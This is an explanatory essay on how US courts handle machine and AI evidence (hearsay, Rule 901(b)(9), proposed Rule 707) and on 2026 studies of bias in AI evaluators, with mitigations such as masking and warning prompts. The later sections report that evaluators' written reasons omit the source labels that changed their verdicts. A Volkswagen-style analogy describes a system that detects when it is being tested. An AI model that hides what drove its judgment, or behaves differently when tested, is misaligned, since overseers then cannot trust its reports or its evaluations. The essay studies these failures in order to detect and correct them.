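In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution offered a Google Earth satellite image in which a digital tack, labelled with GPS coordinates, marked a spot on the American side. The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that if a person had placed and labelled the tack, it would have been a hearsay assertion that the arrest happened there. But the program had placed it automatically from coordinates someone typed in, and a program is not a person, so neither the tack nor its label was hearsay.

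The definition excludes machines because the hearsay rule depends on cross-examination, and, as Furman noted, nobody can cross-examine a machine. One can type questions to a chatbot, but it takes no oath, and its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe what produced that answer. Storing a person's words on a computer doesn't change whether they are hearsay, so an email offered to prove what its writer asserted still needs an exception.

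If an expert relies on a program, Rule 702 applies to the expert's opinion, and the judge can examine the program too. But if the witness is an operator who only "pressed the button", Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, because the operator gives no expert opinion. *Smith v. Arizona* dealt with an expert who relayed an absent analyst's work, but when a program produces the result, there is no analyst. Jeffrey Bellin writes in the abstract of a forthcoming article that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

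Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would cover the case of the police officer. Some hearsay exceptions would also suit machines, especially the residual exception for trustworthy statements, but others make little sense for them. For example, a program can't be too startled to invent a story, and it has no money or liberty to lose by making a damaging admission. Most disputes would therefore be about whether the program is trustworthy, which is close to what Rule 702 already requires judges to decide about experts.

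Authentication doesn't usually test whether a machine's output is accurate either. To authenticate an item, a party normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is, so a printout can be authentic even if the answer it records is wrong. One provision, Rule 901(b)(9), combines authenticity with accuracy by letting a party authenticate an item with evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, identified only nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this provision. The party offering the evidence had relied on it in only two of them.

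Deepfakes raise the opposite problem, since a fake recording may be clear and persuasive even though the events it shows never happened. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a rule for deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, a party who alleges a deepfake would first need evidence from which a jury could find that the item is fake. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. According to Furman, only fifteen reported having dealt with the deepfake issue.

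### How a machine can mislead

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should treat some machines as sources whose credibility matters. When a factfinder relies on a program's output to prove a fact, the output is only as reliable as the process that produced it, which the factfinder usually can't see. Roth grouped the dangers into falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error, which correspond roughly to the ways human testimony goes wrong.

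A machine can give false output without a motive of its own, because its designers can have one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Roth also considered systems that learn to produce misleading output without anyone intending it.

Inarticulateness in a machine is the counterpart of bad narration by a human witness. Suppose the face-recognition program displays "0.92" beside Ellis's photograph. An operator may tell the jury that there is a 92% chance it was Ellis, but the number is only a similarity score, and many other employees would also have reached it.

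Analytical error includes much of what can go wrong with a human witness's perception and memory, along with other faults. A sensor may have worn out, an operator may have typed the wrong number, or the program may contain a bug or rest on a bad assumption. In the 2016 New York murder case against Oral Hillary, two programs analysed the same DNA evidence. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix's supported the prosecution. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use. The two programs could have disagreed even if both ran exactly as designed, because they rested on different assumptions.

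Roth proposed ways to test a program besides cross-examination. The other side would get access to the program before trial so that it could try different inputs and assumptions, and it could impeach the program with its own inconsistent outputs. One advantage such tests can have over cross-examination is that they can be repeated under different conditions. An engineer can show a face-recognition program almost exactly the same corridor a thousand times under different lighting, which a lawyer can't do with the guard.

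### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close the gap by extending the requirements for experts to machines. Daniel Capra explained in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* that if a human witness would have to satisfy *Daubert*, the machine should too. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft Rule 707 for comment, with the Department of Justice voting against.

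The 2025 text applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it satisfied Rule 702(a)–(d). The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as an electronic scale. Furman's examples of evidence the draft would cover included a program's analysis of whether two creative works in a copyright case are substantially similar.

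Some critics thought the rule unnecessary. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the draft addressed speculative future needs. A statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) said parties were unlikely to offer such evidence without an expert because doing so would be risky. But Furman reported that many commentators, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supported the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts.

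Other critics objected to the way the rule worked. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) approved of its goals but predicted that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. This is a reasonable worry, because a rule that sets out how to admit AI output without an expert may lead more parties to try. Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) argued that the comparison with experts was wrong because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That description is accurate, but it doesn't show that the output needs less testing. A jury can rely on a program's conclusion just as it can on an expert's, and in either case it needs some reason to think the conclusion reliable. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

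On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, requires notice to the other side and writes out requirements like those in Rule 702. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a judge could rely on other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The draft's official note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

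The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition may still be too broad, since a thermostat arguably fits it. The redraft also drops the exemption for simple instruments, though it exempts facts that a court can accept as beyond reasonable dispute.

The committee wanted technical experts to examine the redraft before proceeding. It scheduled a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* noted that the subjects included whether the rules on AI evidence and deepfakes were necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid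 concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it could not take effect before December 2029, according to the essay in the *Texas Law Review*.

Ontario may act sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026.

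### Could validation tests be enough?

Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, without an expert, to show that a system is reliable.

The best argument for relying on tests is that knowing how something works is different from knowing how often it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Conversely, an engineer could accurately describe how a face-recognition program was trained without telling the jury how likely a false match is. Modern AI systems are often too complicated for anyone to fully explain a particular output, so strictly requiring an explanation could exclude programs with very low error rates. Experts are also expensive, and an accused person who wants to use AI evidence may be unable to pay for one.

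The argument against is that someone has to interpret the test results and show that the tests resembled the case, that the developer didn't choose only easy tests, and that the version tested was the version used. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether independent evaluators have examined the system, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side has enough information about how the system works. A party can put some of this in writing, but the other side can't question a document about what it leaves out.

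The two positions are closer than they look, because an expert can testify about validation instead of the system's inner workings. Under the redraft's note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but the party offering it may overcome the problem with an expert who describes how the system was trained and with studies showing a low error rate. For most AI evidence, the person who tested the system on similar cases would be a more useful witness than the person who designed it. Test results might be enough without a witness for a fixed version of a program that independent laboratories have tested on inputs like those in the case. The redraft could allow this, but only as an exception.

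The Volkswagen software shows that validation can fail even when the testers are independent and competent. The cars passed official tests because the software could detect when they were being tested, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A court, or a developer validating an AI evaluator before use, therefore needs some tests that the system can't distinguish from real work.

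## How source labels change the scores that AI evaluators give

A developer can test an AI evaluator for errors caused by source labels without knowing the correct score for any text. The developer has it score the same text several times under each of two or more authors' names. If the scores differ more between names than between repeated readings under the same name, the label caused the difference. Researchers who run this experiment assign the labels regardless of who wrote the text, so the labels carry no information about it.

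This label effect is different from an evaluator's preference for its own style. An evaluator may score its own writing highly because the text uses phrasing, structure or kinds of evidence that the evaluator would have chosen. That can happen when nobody has told it who the author is, and swapping labels doesn't measure it.

### One text, six filenames

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran the label test on three current models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He used four documents he had written without AI: an article on junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer in economics, and an extract from a popular book. He gave each document six filenames: "Document" alone, and "Document from" followed by Sergey (his own name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored the writing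 quality of every version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10, which produced 10,944 scores.

Compared with the plain filename and "Sergey" combined, the AI names lowered GPT's average score by 0.09 and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. Claude's increase depends on including the plain filename in the baseline. Popov's figures imply that an AI name and the name "Sergey" each raised Claude's score by about 0.25 over the plain filename, so Claude didn't prefer AI authors to Sergey.

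Shifts of 0.1 or 0.2 are 1–2% of the scale, but the models used less than half of the scale, and the shifts within single documents were often much larger. The table shows two comparisons in which the average shift looks negligible.

| Document | Claude's scores: "Claude" minus rival AI names | Gemini's scores: "Chen" minus "Sergey" |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.56 | −0.35 |
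| Chess article | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | +0.24 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Claude's own name raised the score it gave the exam answer by three-quarters of a point and lowered the score it gave the book extract by more than half a point. Because shifts in opposite directions offset each other, Claude's average shift is only −0.10. The average size of the shifts, ignoring direction, is 0.47, nearly five times as large. The net figure is right for judging whether Claude favours its own name across many documents, but a student whose exam answer gains or loses three-quarters of a point has more reason to care about the figure for that answer. The shifts are not random noise, since each score in the comparison is an average over at least 152 readings.

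Four documents are too few to show how common such reversals are, so Popov ran a second study with 90 texts written by the same three models. He split the label effect into a part that was the same for every text and a part that varied between texts. The constant part accounted for about 63% of the variation for GPT and Gemini but only 18% for Claude.

The effect also depends on how the filename reaches the evaluator. Popov had to include the filename in the prompt, and Claude gave the exam answer 3.56 under the plain filename and 4.25 under its own name. In a small extra run with uploaded files and a different software setup, Claude's name instead lowered the score, from 4.77 to 4.49. A developer therefore can't apply a correction based on Popov's results to another system.

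### "Your own" and "another language model"

A name like "Claude" has a reputation, and an evaluator may not connect the name with itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models did not write stories from the selections, so none could respond to its own writing style.

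For each evaluator, the researchers paired one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored about equally without labels. They then presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher under the "your own" label, depending on the quality being scored. When both selections carried that label, evaluators gave an average of 4.92 to their own and 4.91 to other models', so whether the label was true made no difference. All ten evaluators gave higher scores under the "your own" label than under the "another language model" label. For six of them, the first label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the second lowered scores below it.

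The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the evaluator's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. If the evaluator were simply more generous to work labeled as its own, all three scores would have risen.

Model names seem to have less effect on recent evaluators. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave evaluators pairs of answers, one better than the other, and attributed the worse answer to a strong model such as GPT-5.6 and the better one to a weak model such as Llama-2-7B. They first measured how many verdicts changed when they sent an identical prompt twice, and counted a bias only if the names clearly changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than that. None of the five ordinary language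 models from 2026 met that threshold, but three of the eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, did. The prompt told all the evaluators to ignore the names, so the study tested the names and that instruction together.

Adding any sentence can change a verdict, so the researchers in that study also compared notes about an assistant's identity, such as "refugee", with a neutral control note, "software engineer". For the typed decision models, the identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one. Without the control, the small effect of adding any note might have looked like prejudice.

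### Human and AI authors

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau told the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had 14 AI models rewrite the story in 30 of these styles. The same models then judged whether an English translation of Queneau's version or an AI version matched the style better.

Without labels, the AI evaluators chose the AI version 54.5% of the time. This fell to 39.9% with correct labels and rose to 65.7% with reversed labels, a difference of 25.8 percentage points between the two labeled conditions. In a separate experiment in which GPT-4 wrote all the AI versions, the shift was 13.7 points for 556 human participants and 34.3 points for 13 AI models. The effect on the models persisted when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's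 fame can't fully explain it.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but Popov's second study found an effect in the same direction in current ones. All three scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. This is a difference in scores, whereas the 25.8 percentage points is a difference in choices. A small effect on scores can produce a large effect on choices when the texts are close in quality, as Queneau's and the models' versions were in the evaluators' unlabelled choices. For example, if an evaluator would give one text 5.0 and another 5.1, a label that lowers the second score by 0.12 points reverses its choice.

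### A preference that needs no label

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied how models rank answers that have no source labels. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question.

To separate a model's preference for its own answers from their quality, the researchers compared the place each evaluator gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave it. A simple count of how often a model prefers its own answer would mix the two. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked them best. All eight evaluators favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the weakest model, which ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, placed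 it higher than the others did.

Revealing the names did not strengthen this preference, which fell by 0.09 places on 200 of the questions. Most of the preference must therefore come from something in the answers themselves.

An evaluator may prefer answers from its own or a related model because of their style or because the models share beliefs. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe in pregnancy will say so in its own answers and later approve another answer that agrees. That approval adds no independent evidence, just as a second guard adds none by only repeating what the first said. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the evaluators or their rivals were right about any of them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It measures how much more an evaluator favors its own or a related model's answers than human raters do, then subtracts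 the same difference for six unrelated evaluators. The result was still positive for most pairs of evaluator and answering model.

Not every evaluator favors its own texts. In Popov's second study, with the plain filename, GPT scored its own texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its general severity and the texts' quality, and Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. For all three, the name mattered less than the text. Putting the evaluator's own name on its own text, instead of a rival's name, added 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, and had no clear effect for Claude.

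Chae and colleagues found no general preference among models for their own unlabelled selections after adjusting for quality and excluding two evaluators that gave almost everything similar scores. This fits the idea that self-preference depends on wording, since the selections contained none of the models' own words. But a simple program could still identify, about half the time, which of the ten models had made a selection, so distinctive habits are evidently not enough to make an evaluator favour its own work.

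### Does an evaluator recognise its own work?

An evaluator might also recognise its own text without a label and favour it for that reason. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on whether they could recognise their own text. The models' success varied with the subject and the form of the question, and they generally did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one.

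Much of this apparent recognition was a guess based on quality. Models tended to claim as their own whichever text they thought was better, so they did well against weaker models and often did worse than chance against stronger ones. But quality didn't explain everything, because 21 of 23 model configurations were still estimated to beat chance at picking their own text from a pair when the rival had equal general ability.

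The researchers then trained three smaller models to identify their own text and used them as evaluators. Two of them now ranked their own answers higher, one by as much as 0.76 places, while the third mostly ranked its own lower. The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that preference depends on believed authorship and not just on greater sensitivity to style. That is plausible, and it agrees with the effect of the label "your own" in Chae and colleagues' experiment. But the training had also repeatedly taught the model to select Qwen's text, and that habit could have carried over to the new task without any belief about who wrote the text.

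### Reasons that leave out the label

Many evaluators give a written reason for their verdict, and a developer might hope that this reason would mention any label that influenced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The models compared pairs of factual explanations and pairs of stories. After each pair, the prompt gave a made-up fact about the author of each text, and the researchers then swapped the two facts.

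Swapping the labels "human author" and "large language model" on the stories changed the share of verdicts for the first story by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. But the models mentioned the supposed author in no more than 2% of their reasons, for stories and explanations alike, so someone who read only the reasons would have concluded that the labels had almost no influence.

Other labels came up more often. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons when it compared factual explanations. When it compared stories, it mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons, although swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed its choices by 74 points. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual explanations, where swapping the ethnicities changed its choices by only 3 points. How often a model mentions a label is therefore a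 poor guide to how much the label affects it. The 3-point figure is a net change, so shifts in opposite directions on different pairs would cancel out, as with Popov's averages.

Haverals and Martin found something more troubling than silence. They compared 5,846 pairs of reasons in which the same model discussed the same two texts under correct and reversed labels. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of them, and its standards often changed too. When a model discussed in both reasons whether the texts obeyed the rules of the style, the argument switched to favouring the other text 30% of the time. Arguments about clarity switched only 9% of the time. For every standard, at least 85% of the switches favoured the text labelled as human. (Three AI models classified the arguments, so the exact rates depend on their accuracy.)

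One of the styles forbids the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them, while the English translation of Queneau's contained none. AI evaluators chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% when it was labeled as human-written. GPT-4o mini praised GPT-4's version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Human participants chose it less often when it was labeled as human-written, though only about thirty people judged it under each label.

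In both studies, the models gave their choice first and the reason afterwards. The reason therefore can't have led to the choice, and it is unsurprising that the two fit together, whatever caused the choice. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could in principle reveal more, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) warns that this reasoning can also omit factors that affect the decision. It proposes an automated search for such factors, in which one model suggests features that might matter and the program varies each one in the input to see whether the decision changes even though the reasoning never cites that feature. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) applies a similar test to evaluators, checking whether both their rankings and their explanations stay the same when irrelevant cues change.

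The evaluators in *The Judge Who Never Admits* are at least a generation older than those Popov tested, so the 2% figure may not hold for current models. Popov's experiment can't update it, because he asked the evaluators for only a number, with no explanation. Until a developer has measured the rate for the evaluator in use, swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is the safer way to look for a label's influence.

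### When the source is a good reason

An evaluator is sometimes right to respond to a label, because the label can be evidence of whether an answer is correct. Suppose an evaluator reads a technical answer that it can only partly check, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is correct. Suppose also that, among answers that look equally good to it, specialists wrote 60% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A true label saying that a specialist wrote this answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the chance that the answer is correct to 82%.

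Suppose a researcher instead attaches the same label by tossing a coin. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the chance stays at 60%, and an evaluator that moves to 82% is badly wrong. It has behaved the same way in both cases, and it can't tell from the prompt which case it is in. Swapping labels can therefore show that a label changes a verdict and by how much, but not whether the evaluator would do worse with true labels than with none. To find that out, a developer must compare the evaluator's accuracy with and without true labels, on answers that somebody has independently checked.

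Some tasks, such as counting the letter "e" in a story, don't require an evaluator to know who wrote the text. Popov asked only about the quality of the writing, and the evaluators had the full text, so the author's name should have added no relevant information. It is also hard to see what sensible inference from Claude's name would raise the score of an exam answer and lower the score of an article about chess.

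An evaluator sometimes has reason to consider a text's date. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one of two texts as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. Swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices towards the text labelled as newer by 30 points for factual explanations and by 16 points for stories. An evaluator that can't check the science has some reason to prefer a recent explanation, because it is more likely to be correct, but a story's age doesn't make it worse.

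Invented citations are harder to classify. Lukassen and colleagues added them to answers to test whether apparent authority would sway evaluators. The typed decision models became less likely to choose the answers that had them. With a fake citation on the worse answer, a typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, and with one on the better answer it fell to 41%. Fake citations on the better answer also changed the verdicts of the ordinary language models from 2026. The researchers scored these changes as errors because the rest of the answer was the same. But a fabricated reference is a real defect, so marking the answer down may be right. If the evaluators would mark an answer down just as heavily for a genuine reference, they are biased against citations. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could settle this.

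## Telling an AI evaluator to ignore the source, or hiding the source from it

A developer who finds that source labels distort an evaluator's scores can tell the evaluator to ignore the labels, much as a judge gives jurors a limiting instruction. Another option is masking, the counterpart of redaction in law, which removes source labels and other marks of origin before the evaluator reads the work. The developer can also keep the source information but have the content and the source assessed separately, then combine the two assessments by a rule written in advance. The law has no exact equivalent, though the old test for informants' tips also made the police address an informant's honesty and basis of knowledge separately.

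Telling jurors to ignore forbidden evidence reduces its influence but doesn't always remove it, and in *Bruton* the Supreme Court refused to rely on such instructions for the most damaging kind. Experiments on AI evaluators have found something similar. They have also found that an evaluator told to ignore the source may ignore real differences in quality too, a side effect that researchers seldom looked for in jurors.

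### When a citation is part of the quality

An instruction to ignore the source has to make clear what counts as the source. This is easy for an author's name but harder for citations. Suppose two answers give the same correct drug dose for the same reasons, but one adds a reference. If the evaluator only has to decide whether the dose is right, the reference is irrelevant. If a doctor needs to check the answer before using it, a reference that leads to the right page makes the answer better. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, two of the five grading criteria were the quality of an answer's sources and how easily a reader could verify it, so removing the citations would have removed part of what the evaluators had to grade.

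*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) introduces TraceJudgeBench, a set of tests of whether evaluators can ignore decorative citations and still notice better support. In each test, an evaluator compares a plain answer with one that has citation-style additions, such as source titles, sentence numbers or blocks of quoted evidence. The evaluator chooses one or declares a tie, and sees each pair in both orders.

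In some pairs, both answers have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie. The researchers made 200 such pairs from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. One question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and explain that both men were American, but the dressed answer then repeats that evidence as a block of citations. When the prompt asked only for the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the dressed version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The models almost never chose the plain version.

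The appearance of having sources, rather than length, explains this preference. When the researchers added only source titles, GPT-5.5 still chose the longer answer 58.8% of the time, but when they added only padding, it chose the plain answer 99.5% of the time.

A preference like this can change which system appears best. In a small tournament between ways of answering questions, GPT-5.5 scored complete answers with citations 98 out of 100 and equally complete answers without citations 67. After masking, both scored 83.

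In another 100 pairs, both final answers are correct but the plain one is better, because the dressed one leaves out or weakens a step in the reasoning. For example, both answers say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. The plain answer gives evidence about a people called the Mascogos and connects them to the Black Seminoles, while the dressed answer leaves out the connection. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

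### Stricter and stricter instructions

Zhao and colleagues wrote five prompts, from a simple request for the better answer (L0) to a strict rule about ties (L4). Strict instructions eliminated the preference for citations, and all three evaluators declared a tie on every equivalent HotpotQA pair. The table shows how often the evaluators chose the better answer in the 100 pairs with a real difference.

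| Prompt | Main instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Choose the better answer or a tie | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| L1 | Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| L2 | Ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| L3 | Judge correctness first, and use completeness of support only to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
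| L4 | Declare a tie if both final answers are correct, even if one has better support | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| Masking | Compare records of the answers without citations | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Nearly all the lost decisions became ties. The collapse at L4 is unsurprising, because its prompt told the evaluators to disregard the difference the annotators had noticed. The researchers included that prompt as a stress test, not a recommendation.

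The results for L3 are more worrying. That prompt expressly allowed evaluators to prefer the answer with more complete support, but Claude and DeepSeek often did not. Claude declared ties on 42% of the pairs, and the annotators had seen a possible tie in only about one in eight of those, so it was not just declaring ties where people were also unsure.

How much an instruction lowers the score depends on the evaluator and the material. GPT-5.5 scored almost as well until L4, while Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, fell to 43% at L3. On a separate set of 50 pairs about financial calculations, DeepSeek fell to 46% at L3, but Claude stayed at 94%.

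The mildest warning, L1, may often be enough. In another 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and people mostly saw a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the dressed answer in 50.5% of these comparisons at L0 and in none at L1. On the pairs with a real difference, L1 lowered each of the three evaluators' scores by at most three percentage points. For the equivalent pairs, the published tables compare only the plain and strict prompts, so a developer would still have to test the mild warning on them.

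### Masking before judging

The masking procedure in TraceJudgeBench uses two calls to the evaluator. In the first call, the evaluator turns both answers into records with fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that connects them, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out source titles, citation marks and passage numbers. In the second call, the evaluator compares the records without seeing the original answers.

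With this procedure, the three evaluators in the table and two open-weight models chose the better answer in 96.5–100% of comparisons. The three in the table also declared a tie on every equivalent pair, so masking removed the bias without hiding real differences. But it worked because the researchers had decided which fields to keep. An earlier version that kept only what mattered to correctness could remove the difference in support along with the citations, just as redacting a confession can distort it.

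The experiment doesn't show that the masked comparison alone produced the result. To fill in the field for missing support, the evaluator has to judge the answers while it can still see the citations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this first step may do part of the grading. A court would have a similar problem if jurors never heard a confession but received a summary of the other evidence from someone who had heard it.

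The two calls also cost five to six times as much as one, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Masking is much cheaper when the source is in a separate field, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer, because an ordinary program can delete the field without a model call.

### Naming the bias, or asking for a second look

A developer can also warn an evaluator about a particular bias, or ask it to criticise its own verdict and decide again. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on seven biases. To test for deference to authority, they added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon only to the wrong answers. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the correct answer.

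| Evaluator | Ordinary prompt | Bias named in the prompt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Naming the bias worked better than self-critique here because it came before the verdict. Claude got 106 of the 500 cases wrong under the ordinary prompt. Naming the bias corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

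Across all seven biases, self-critique was more dependable than naming the bias. It improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of evaluator and bias, whereas naming the bias improved results in 13, worsened them in seven and left them unchanged in one. Most of the declines were small.

In the authority test, the citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so an evaluator that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the warning also makes evaluators reject correct answers with genuine references. Any test of a warning about authority needs some pairs in which the answer with citations is correct, and TraceJudgeBench includes such pairs.

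A developer can name only the biases that somebody has thought of. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had one model search for biases in another by rewriting wrong answers and studying the mistakes the second model then made. Starting from seven known biases, they reported 14 to 48 effective biases for each of seven small models, including a preference for unusual information. The counts are probably too high, because the researchers accepted a bias if it raised the error rate at all, which can happen by chance. Yin and colleagues also asked Claude whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict. For some biases, this worked about as well as naming the bias in the critique, but on the authority test it raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

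### Earlier scores and incomplete records

An evaluator's prompt often contains an earlier verdict on the same work, for instance when a writer resubmits a rejected text after revising it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators judge such work independently of the earlier verdict. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an earlier score, which had been chosen at random from below the pass mark.

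Adding the earlier score and the attempt number to the prompt lowered the average score from seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The settlement demands in the experiments on judges had a similar effect on damages. But the earlier score may not account for the whole drop, because the prompt also included the attempt number.

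The researchers then warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and other information about revisions. For one summary, this information had lowered its average score by 0.43, from 4.25 to 3.82. With the warning, the information still lowered the average by 0.46, from 4.50 to 4.04. GPT-4.1 had also given higher scores when the earlier score was higher, and the warning almost eliminated that effect. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63.

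The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to sort business messages into three categories. On 219 messages, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. The warning was less successful on another 222 messages, which an earlier system had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them without the old label and 22.5% with it. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend masking, which means leaving irrelevant information out of the prompt, where possible.

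Masking is harder to justify when the information is useful but incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked evaluators to check whether answers cited internet standards that a newer document had replaced. The evaluators saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some conditions, a line from an official record. When the record was correct, the evaluators caught nearly every outdated citation.

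The researchers then deleted 24 replacements from the record, so it listed those old documents as still in force. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but only nine with the faulty record. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 to one. Both had enough information to notice the problem but evidently relied on the record instead.

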